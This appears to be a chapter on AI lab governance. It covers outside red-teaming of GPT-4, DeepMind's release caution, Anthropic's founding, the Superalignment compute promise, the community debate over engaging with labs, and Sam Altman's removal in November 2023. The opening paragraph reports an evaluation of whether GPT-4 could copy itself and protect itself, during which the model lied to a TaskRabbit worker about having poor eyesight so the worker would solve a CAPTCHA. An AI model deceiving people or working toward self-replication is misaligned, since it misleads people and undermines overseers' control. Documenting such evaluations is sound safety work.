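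The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, ran the test closest to the AI safety community's main worry. The center examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. Researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether, starting with a small budget on a rented server, it could earn money, set up more copies and protect itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Overall, it was ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own.

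The centre tested earlier versions of the model and could not retrain them for the task. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and solve problems better, both of which might help a system act alone. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could judge the risk reliably until the centre had tested the final model and done its own retraining. It launched anyway, four days after its own staff had run adversarial tests on the launch version. The centre could advise OpenAI but had no power to delay the release.

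OpenAI's staff also asked whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between labs. Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues worked on the question, and OpenAI recruited outside forecasters with good records in prediction contests. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published this finding on the day it released GPT-4, but did not publish the size of the expected effect, which may have been small. It went ahead with the launch even though its researchers had found a reason for delay that its Charter treated as serious.

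A company with no safety staff would still have needed some months to turn GPT-4 into a product, and businesses would have wanted a model that refused to discuss bomb-making. But the company would have been much less likely to test for self-replication or commission forecasts about racing. OpenAI gave concern about racing as one reason it had spent six months on safety work. Yet it released ChatGPT in the middle of that period, and in February Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing. Those two launches probably undid most of any slowing effect the delay had on the race.

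Outside testing lasted longer than any single delay. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI had used it for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and had published accounts of the tests on several later models.

### What is known about DeepMind

The influence of DeepMind's safety staff is much harder to assess, because the lab has published almost nothing about the projects that its internal review committee changed or stopped. The best-known case is AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts, including some on biological security, before it published the code and a large database of predictions in 2021. Their advice may have shaped the release.

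DeepMind was slower to publish and release its language models. It described Gopher in December 2021, a year after the date on the model's documentation, and it never opened Sparrow to the public. Safety researchers worked on both models and may have argued for caution. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that invented facts could embarrass the company and draw users away from its search engine. Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests its caution depended partly on the absence of a competitor. No public document shows a DeepMind safety researcher stopping or delaying a particular release.

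### Leaving to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who announced GPT-2, left OpenAI well before it launched ChatGPT. They founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks.

When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said that he and the colleagues leaving with him would probably focus their new project less on product development and more on research. The founders later said they expected AI to keep improving as models grew, and thought this called for much more attention to safety. Amodei has denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal. He said they wanted a lab whose leaders they could trust, and that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive. This fits reports that his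 group asked the board to remove Altman before leaving, though it is also the account that best serves his interests as head of a rival company.

OpenAI lost much of the team behind GPT-3 and senior people who had the standing to hold back a model and had done so before. They might have questioned the launch of ChatGPT if they had stayed. But they had already lost a dispute with Altman, and he probably would not have given them a veto two years later.

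Defenders of the safety staff argue that a careful lab at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere. Anthropic had a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. In September 2023 it published a policy that called for stronger precautions if tests found dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each company wrote its own policy and could change it. The order of events supports the claim that Anthropic set an example, but the British government had also asked the labs for safety policies before its AI summit in autumn 2023.

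Critics answer that a third lab gave the other two another rival to fear. If OpenAI did hurry ChatGPT out because it expected a chatbot from Anthropic, Anthropic helped speed up the race even while it was holding Claude back. A lab that keeps a model private can't easily convince its competitors that it will go on doing so. Anthropic also needed investors and, before long, customers, so its plan to do less product development did not last.

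On the evidence up to 2023, the founders gained control over one lab's precautions and lost whatever influence they had at another. Whether that was a good trade depends largely on how many people would have built large language models anyway, and how soon.

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and Sutskever sat on the board. On paper, the team was in a stronger position than any safety team before it.

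The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and did not grow with the company. Suppose that capacity was 100 units, of which the team was promised 20. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, it would reach 1,600 units after four years, and the team's 20 would be 1.25 per cent of the total. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If OpenAI's total capacity grew that fast, the team's share would fall below 0.1 per cent over the same four years.

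The team did not receive even the promised computing power, according to about half a dozen people familiar with it who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter and which never came close to 20 per cent. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, repeatedly refused. Murati and others took part in these decisions. One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

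Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources. Still, OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the office and the team lost its only member influential enough to fight for its budget, but another said the shortage had existed from the start.

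If the majority are right, the team got roughly what it would have got without any promise. It published research, including experiments in December 2023 on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but it had to give up more ambitious ideas. GPUs were scarce after ChatGPT's success, and any that went to the team could not be used to serve customers or train the next product.

### The departures of 2024

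Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months, among them Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including Schulman, a co-founder who had led the work on training GPT-4 with human feedback. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic.

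When he left OpenAI, Leike urged the colleagues who remained to bring about the "cultural change that's needed", according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research division, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered whether this might help. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner than a separate team would. Altman and Brockman wanted more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. But a researcher inside a product team reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and nobody in the new arrangement had a protected budget.

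Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI dissolved her team too. The Mendocino Voice reports that she placed the end of the Superalignment team at about the same time, but Kahn reported it as it happened, in May 2024, and is more likely to be right. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed her in cross-examination on the need for huge amounts of computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

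The resignations changed some things at OpenAI. They drew attention to its non-disparagement agreements, under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company or even acknowledged the clause. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. He promised to correct the paperwork. Later that month the board created a safety and security committee with Altman as a member. He left it in September, when the committee gained the power to delay a release.

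OpenAI could make these changes to contracts and oversight quickly once the old arrangements had become embarrassing. The departures did not restore the team or its computing power, and they left fewer people at the company to ask for either.

### Which decisions staff could move

Safety staff had the most success influencing decisions that they carried out themselves or that required the lab to give up little. They could choose what to test for, invite outsiders to help, train a model to refuse requests and publish what they found. In 2019, safety staff at OpenAI could also withhold a model for months, because OpenAI was still a research lab and some of them were running it.

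Safety staff had much less influence when their requests competed with a product. OpenAI did not delay GPT-4 by another six months in response to the forecasts, and staff did not get the GPUs they had been publicly promised. They also could not replace the chief executive, although Amodei's group reportedly tried. Their skills gave them some bargaining power, but it was hard to use more than once, since a researcher who carried out a threat to resign could not take part in the next decision.

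Firmer terms might have helped. OpenAI could have agreed not to release GPT-4 until outside testers had examined the final version. It could have stated the Superalignment promise as a number of GPUs per quarter and let the nonprofit board check the accounts. Sutskever sat on that board when OpenAI made the promise, and was probably the only member of the safety staff who could have insisted on such terms.

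## The argument over whether engagement bought influence or helped a race

By 2023 safety staff had changed some of OpenAI's decisions, but they had also helped it build products and recruit. The AI safety community argued for eight years about whether the influence justified the help. Its members often failed to distinguish starting or funding a new lab from cooperating with one that already exists. Someone can regret that OpenAI was founded and still take a job there without being inconsistent.

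### Should a careful lab publish its work?

The argument began within days of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. Musk and Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would be safer than a few, because most people are good and their AIs could together contain a villain's AI. Altman said everyone would be able to use whatever the lab developed.

Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that the greater danger was a builder who didn't worry about losing control of his AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because testing takes time. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join him and give him a lead he can use for testing, but he loses that lead if he publishes his results as he goes.

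This argument assumes that AI will be hard to control and will go from harmless to overwhelming quickly. If AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, publishing makes more sense because it stops one company from monopolising the technology. Alexander used an example from evolution to defend the assumption that the change will be quick. He said evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to humans with spears, and humans then took only tens of thousands more to build nuclear weapons. The example shows that small changes in a brain can have huge effects, but it is weak evidence of how fast engineers will make such changes.

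Bill Hibbard replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. If so, Dr. Amoral would need a data centre as well as the plans, and other people might notice him building it. Hibbard has been right so far that the leading models are expensive, but the expense doesn't stop careless people who can afford it.

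Sutskever privately accepted much of Alexander's worry. In the email to Musk that Willison (2024) quotes, he said OpenAI should become less open over time, so outsiders were arguing over a policy that one of the lab's leaders already expected to drop. He also granted that open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware, but he thought sharing everything was useful in the meantime "for recruitment purposes".

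Bostrom considered the question more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He thought openness about safety methods and goals would probably help. But according to the abstract, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about science and source code might tighten the competition so much that a lab could win only by skipping safety measures. The safety community was divided. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving the power to create AGI in a few hands.

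### Did OpenAI start a race or join one?

Alexander had some sympathy for OpenAI's founders. He had the impression from talking to people in the field that several teams were moving faster than anyone had expected, and OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation". The basic case for engagement is much the same, that if others will build AGI anyway, staying away leaves the labs with fewer careful people.

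In his April 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman argued that the lab did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If the research did lead there, he wrote, OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but two close rivals would each hurry because the other was hurrying.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead towards superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was diverting money and attention from groups that worked on the long-term problem. Newcomers would also have trouble finding those groups, because a lab that mostly made AI more capable would dominate the field's public image. Hoffman wrote that many people had tried to give him the best case for OpenAI, but none would say they themselves thought it had been a good idea as conceived.

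His readers disputed the idea of a two-lab race. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. Another, Andrew Schreiber, thought AlphaGo had done far more to provoke a race, because Go is so important in China, Japan and Korea and their governments would not want DeepMind to humiliate them again. A third reader saw an advantage in combining safety with leading research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had struggled to get people to listen to its ideas, but they might listen to the same ideas from a lab whose technical work they admired.

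These are good replies, but the first also weakens the case for seeking influence at OpenAI. If half a dozen labs are already racing, one more adds less danger, but a seat on its board also matters less. Hoffman's case also looked stronger after ChatGPT. Google had employed large AI research groups for years, yet announced its own chatbot only after OpenAI's success. Even if the race had begun before 2015, a newcomer could still speed it up.

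Yudkowsky went much further than Hoffman, writing that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* reports that he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive" on the day of the launch. In April 2022 he put the chance of survival at zero, according to TIME (2023). Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as later saying that OpenAI's managers were noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that "None of this makes a difference".

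If no lab can make superintelligence safe with any foreseeable method, the only useful thing an insider could obtain is a halt. The wider case for engagement therefore depends on the problem being moderately hard, so that a careless lab would probably fail to solve it but a careful one would have a reasonable chance.

Some people did not want this criticism aired at all. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one participant argued that public debate would have no effect on the lab but might start a culture war. Another answered that many readers cared about alignment and might change their relationship with OpenAI as a result. The second participant seems right, since the lab recruited from this community, and holding back criticism to keep a lab's goodwill also keeps information from potential recruits.

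### The case for keeping friends in the labs

In August 2022 Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asked readers to imagine oil executives and environmental activists as one community that went to the same parties, and said AI worked this way. By then he thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind. He still opposed turning against the labs, and called the case for doing so "pretty slim, actually".

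His main reason was that a campaign of shame would hurt the companies most susceptible to it. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because their leaders were persuaded or their staff resigned, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. American regulation could similarly give China the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

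Alexander said he had made up the dates, and the choice depends heavily on them. Suppose a disaster is 10 percentage points less likely if the careful lab builds AGI first, and each extra year of safety research lowers the risk by 2 points whichever builds it. A four-year delay lowers the risk by 8 points, so the careful lab in 2040 is slightly safer than the careless company four years later. A six-year delay lowers it by 12 points, so the careless company is safer. Alexander acknowledged that a thirty-year gap might give researchers time for a revolution in alignment.

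He also valued what the labs gave in return. They employed good safety teams, paid them well and let them use the latest models. They were also listening to one group's proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most future safety researchers would come from the wider field of AI, where people might start to see the safety community as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Grace (2022) answered him that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was not sure that anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the community had put much less effort into considering the idea before dismissing it than into the technical problem. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, including nuclear power and human cloning. American regulators had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades, although strep A infections killed 500,000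 people a year. These cases show that restraint is possible, but few involved a handful of rich companies each afraid of losing a whole market, so they are weaker evidence of how likely it is.

Grace also rejected the idea that asking for slower progress would betray friends in the labs. Most researchers do not want to destroy the world, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. "Caution is cooperative", she wrote. The labs might punish people for asking, but she saw that as a risk to weigh rather than a reason for guilt, and added that people outside the safety community could ask instead. The best reply, which she quotes, comes from the researcher Steven Byrnes. He expected a push for regulation to fail, because politicians and voters like new technology, and to make AI researchers hostile to safety work.

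### When it makes sense to race

Much of Alexander's case assumes that a careful lab should try to stay ahead. Grace tested this with a simple game between two players, each of whom either builds powerful AI or holds back. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. That is an ordinary arms race, and building is always the better move. Grace then added a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys both players' 10 units. One player's average result is then:

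| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. Two players who trust each other can both hold back and lose nothing, while two who expect each other to race will both race and lose 6 units each.

With the same payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and never better if it is above 90 per cent. Between those figures, each player should copy the other. But these payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player should start building alone only when the chance of destruction is below about 8 per cent. A player whose rival is already building should still build if the chance is below 90 per cent, because the rival has already created the danger.

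So a person could reasonably think it was reckless to found the first AGI lab but sensible to found the second. But this reasoning relies on the game's assumption that a second builder adds no danger, which Hoffman denied.

In Grace's more detailed model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and safety work also helps the rival, at half strength. She chose numbers that seemed to favour racing, including a rival who put no effort into safety and only a 7 per cent chance that unaligned AI would cause doom. The best policy was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because this brought the rival halfway to full safety. She thought the model probably wasn't very good and that its answer was sensitive to the numbers. The model gives some support for publishing safety methods from inside a lab, provided that competitors use them, but none for work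 that mainly helps the lab win.

### Advice to people with a job offer

For most people in the community, the question was whether to take a job at a leading lab. 80,000 Hours reviewed these jobs in June 2023 and concluded that "it's complicated". It thought some were among the most useful jobs in the world, and others harmful. It advised readers to avoid making the training of very large models more efficient, and to be wary of marketing and fundraising, unless they felt "awesome" about the lab being a force for good. For people early in their careers, it expected skills and contacts to matter more than any direct effect. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours was Open Philanthropy, which had an interest in defending its own decision to engage with OpenAI.

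80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes it more capable, and published the eleven answers in *Anonymous advice*. One contributor noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, and the safety benefits of having a worried person there could easily be larger. Another said in effect that this average is misleading, because a few top researchers account for much of the progress. Both may be right, in which case the advice should be most cautious for the most talented people, whom the labs most want to hire.

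A third contributor argued that some safety work takes time. Suppose a problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years after AGI arrives before somebody causes a disaster. Researchers could do half the work in those 5 years, but they would need 10 years before AGI arrives to do the other half, so speeding up AGI may leave them too little time to finish. The argument applies only to problems that researchers can identify in advance, and the contributor admitted that few people can identify them.

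Several contributors feared that a job at a lab would change the person who took it. One contributor said they would not be surprised if somebody joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk overblown without ever meeting an argument that would have convinced them before. The proposed remedies were to keep friends who worry about AI and to avoid depending on the salary. 80,000 Hours recommended having enough savings for six to twelve months. But employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, so a change of mind may be an improvement, and even the employee may find it hard to tell whether it is.

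Defenders of these jobs hoped that employees would act as part of a lab's "conscience". One contributor suggested spending at least 95 per cent of working time on doing the job well, because managers listen more to criticism from good employees. But in many jobs, doing the work well also speeds up the lab.

Another contributor thought the main benefit would come from trust between labs. In their view, working on capabilities would be justified if an employee honestly lowered, by 1 per cent, one leading lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it, but 0.1 per cent might be too little. It is hard to imagine how anyone could measure this. The contributor advised people who could not judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

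80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) originally listed the chance to shape a lab's policies among the advantages of working there. After a major revision in August 2024, it warned that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It also rejected the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. A company picks the applicant it thinks best, so the next choice would probably do the job less well, which is better if the job is harmful. The revised review still recommended safety and security jobs at the labs to people who suited them.

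### The disagreement as an inequality

Engagement reduces risk overall if

q × R > A

where q is the increase in the chance that the lab makes the right choice at a pivotal moment, R is the risk that this choice would avert, and A is the risk that engagement adds by speeding up AI and making the lab more respectable. R and A are measured in percentage points of the chance of catastrophe.

The numbers below are illustrative. Both people think the right choice would avert 10 points of risk and that AGI arriving a year sooner would add 2 points.

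| | Optimist | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of changing the pivotal choice (q) | 3% | 1% |
| Benefit (q × R) | 0.30 points | 0.10 points |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 1 week | 26 weeks |
| Risk from the lost time | 0.04 points | 1.00 point |
| Risk from added legitimacy | 0.02 points | 0.05 points |
| Total added risk (A) | 0.06 points | 1.05 points |

The optimist estimates that engagement does five times as much good as harm, while the critic estimates that it does about ten times as much harm as good. Swapping their estimates of acceleration, with everything else unchanged, reverses both conclusions, though the critic's only barely, while swapping their estimates of influence reverses neither. Engagement stops being worthwhile at about seven weeks of acceleration under the optimist's other estimates and at about nine days under the critic's.

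Estimates of the acceleration varied widely. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses for ChatGPT alone ranged from one week to sixteen. One participant in a discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant, who approved of it, guessed that people with effective altruist motives had sped up AI development by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He still thought their presence was probably good overall, so he must have valued their influence highly or thought the lost time mattered little.

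The answer can also reverse depending on how much harm lost time does. Christiano feared that slower progress early on would lead to faster progress later, and others added that chips would keep improving in the meantime. On that view, losing a week now does little harm and might even help. 80,000 Hours took the argument seriously but guessed that having less time to prepare mattered more.

Short timelines raise both the value of influence and the harm from acceleration, so the inequality only partly supports Open Philanthropy's belief that a board seat would be most valuable if AGI came soon. If AGI is near, the labs already in the lead will probably build it, and influence over them is worth more. If AGI is decades away, the lab may have lost its lead and the director may have left by then. But a month of acceleration also does more damage when few months are left. The two sides are also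 connected because influence is valuable only at a leading lab, and a lab has to keep advancing AI to stay in the lead.

### What anyone could check by the autumn of 2023

OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 proprietary, partly for commercial reasons, so the fear that it would give its best work to everyone was not realized. A race did develop, as critics had predicted, with Anthropic as a third competitor, but nobody could say how fast the others would have gone without OpenAI.

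Alexander was right that friendly labs let safety researchers work with their newest models. There was less evidence for his fear that public opposition would end this access. In July 2023, four months after the open letter calling for a pause, OpenAI created its Superalignment team. But a longer campaign might have had a different effect, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want safety researchers.

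OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were still secret in 2023, so outsiders could not tell whether insiders were keeping quiet. The small number of complaints from former staff that year was therefore poor evidence that they were content.

No one could check the most important numbers in the inequality either. Nobody knew what would have happened without OpenAI, or how Facebook or a Chinese lab would handle a potentially dangerous system. Karnofsky had not publicly named a decision that his board seat had changed, and the public had not yet seen OpenAI's directors overrule its chief executive.

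## The attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four were leaving the board. At first, public accounts of these events relied mainly on anonymous sources. Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since explained much of how the dismissal came about, but less about why the directors agreed to reinstate him.

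### Sutskever's memo

Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner testified the attempt started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. In excerpts from his 1 October 2025 deposition, posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had already considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had made no plans because he didn't think it could succeed until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, which gave him that majority.

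Sutskever talked to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which has not become public.

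Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever accepted what she told him without checking it with the other people involved. For example, he wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that the firm fired Altman.) Sutskever also wrote about an allegation that Altman had falsely told Murati that a model could skip the internal safety board. He had not spoken to the lawyer whose advice was in question, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the board had reviewed the model.

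In the memo he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his mind.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests, because so much of it depended on Murati. Some of it also concerned Sutskever's own position, since he accused Altman of telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. But Murati later repeated her main complaints under oath, and Sutskever had little to gain by repeating his, as he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties make his accusations against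 Altman more credible, but they are also a reason to treat his criticisms of the board with a little more caution.

### Toner's paper and the votes on the board

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI credible. They compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman confronted her about it, according to press reports from that November. Sutskever testified that he found it a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He said that he had expressed support at least once for removing Toner or asking her to leave, and that he had discussed the matter with Altman.

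Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that by then the outside directors were already talking seriously about firing him. If her dates are right, the quarrel over the paper may have hurried the dismissal but did not cause it. Her seat mattered because the directors who wanted Altman out needed every vote they had. They had also been arguing for months over who should fill the vacancies. The table is based on the assumptions that a dismissal needed a majority of the directors in office and that Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have voted for it in every case.

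| Make-up of the board | Votes needed | Votes for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| The six directors of November 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Toner leaves and her seat stays empty | 3 | 3 |
| A supporter of Altman takes Toner's seat | 4 | 3 |
| Toner stays and one supporter of Altman joins | 4 | 4 |
| Toner stays and two supporters of Altman join | 5 | 4 |

Replacing one of the directors who wanted to remove Altman, or appointing two of his allies, would have ended their majority. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. That may well be true, but they also had good reason to hurry because they could lose their majority at any time.

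### Five days in November

This table labels the evidence for what followed as "sworn" (testimony in Musk's case), "documented" (a public statement or a message written at the time) or "reported" (press accounts).

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, removes Brockman as a director and makes Murati interim chief executive | Documented; the vote is sworn |
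| Weekend of 18–19 November | Directors discuss a merger with Anthropic's leaders | Sworn; details disputed |
| Weekend of 18–19 November | Altman, Microsoft and the board negotiate over his return | Documented in part |
| Night of 19–20 November | The board appoints Emmett Shear in Murati's place; Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs | Documented |
| Monday 20 November | Nearly all the staff threaten to leave; Sutskever changes sides | Documented and sworn |
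| Late on Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman | Documented |

According to an account Brockman posted on the night of the firing, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a call, and told him on that call at noon on Friday that he was fired. Brockman chaired the board but was not on the call. A few minutes later he learned that he had lost his board seat but could stay on as OpenAI's president. He resigned that day.

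The directors' announcement gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" and had made it harder for the board to do its job, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The announcement mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of what Altman had hidden, and the directors published none in the days that followed.

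Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning. He said one of the directors should have called him and described the affair as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. When he asked the directors for specifics, he could not get a clear answer, and he came to suspect "jealousies". McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of their exact words.

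OpenAI's executives met the directors and argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath and recalled that she put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

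Her remark was defensible under OpenAI's charter, since the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival. But it was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs were at stake, and the staff quoted it in their letter to the board.

### The call with Anthropic

On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the idea, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

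Toner publicly disputed this after the transcript appeared, saying that she had not made the call happen and that the other directors had not favoured a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. Neither she nor Sutskever denies that the call took place. Her reply was not under oath, but Sutskever was recalling a hectic weekend two years later and was unsure of several details, including the day.

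A merger with Anthropic had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, but Anthropic was not known to be close. By talking to a competitor's founders within two days of the dismissal, the directors also made it easier to believe that they had wanted a merger all along.

### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Altman texted Murati throughout the negotiations, and the trial made some of the texts public. He told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept "a configuration", presumably a new set of directors. The Verge (2026) reported that he and Nadella had answered that it did not work and that they would have to prepare for "plan b". At about 2.30 on Monday morning Altman asked Murati how things looked. She replied, "Directionally very bad". He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She told him that the directors were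 convinced and had taken her through all their reasons he could not be chief executive.

Shear, the second interim chief executive in three days, had run the video-streaming company Twitch and had no part in the dispute. The same night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the firing Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them and many of their colleagues. He wanted to stop the group from starting a company or going to Google or Musk.

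On Monday the staff released a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. Otherwise the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of The Verge's trial coverage, reports that more than 750 people eventually signed. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 97 per cent signed.

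Not all of the 750 people who signed did so out of confidence in Altman. The safety researcher Rosie Campbell signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She told the jury that Altman's return seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to Sarkari Forms. Once most of the staff had signed, refusing also meant staying out of a majority that was likely to win, while adding another name carried little risk.

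Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. Someone who hoped to sell $1 million of stock in the pending share sale would probably have lost the chance if the company had collapsed. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return. Nobody knows how many people signed for this reason, and Sutskever, who owned shares, testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

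Sutskever and Murati both signed. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the employees to cheer at Altman's removal, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". At trial he said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes a report that Sutskever gave the same fear as his reason for originally complaining about Altman. If both accounts are right, he was trying to save the company each time but changed his mind about what endangered it.

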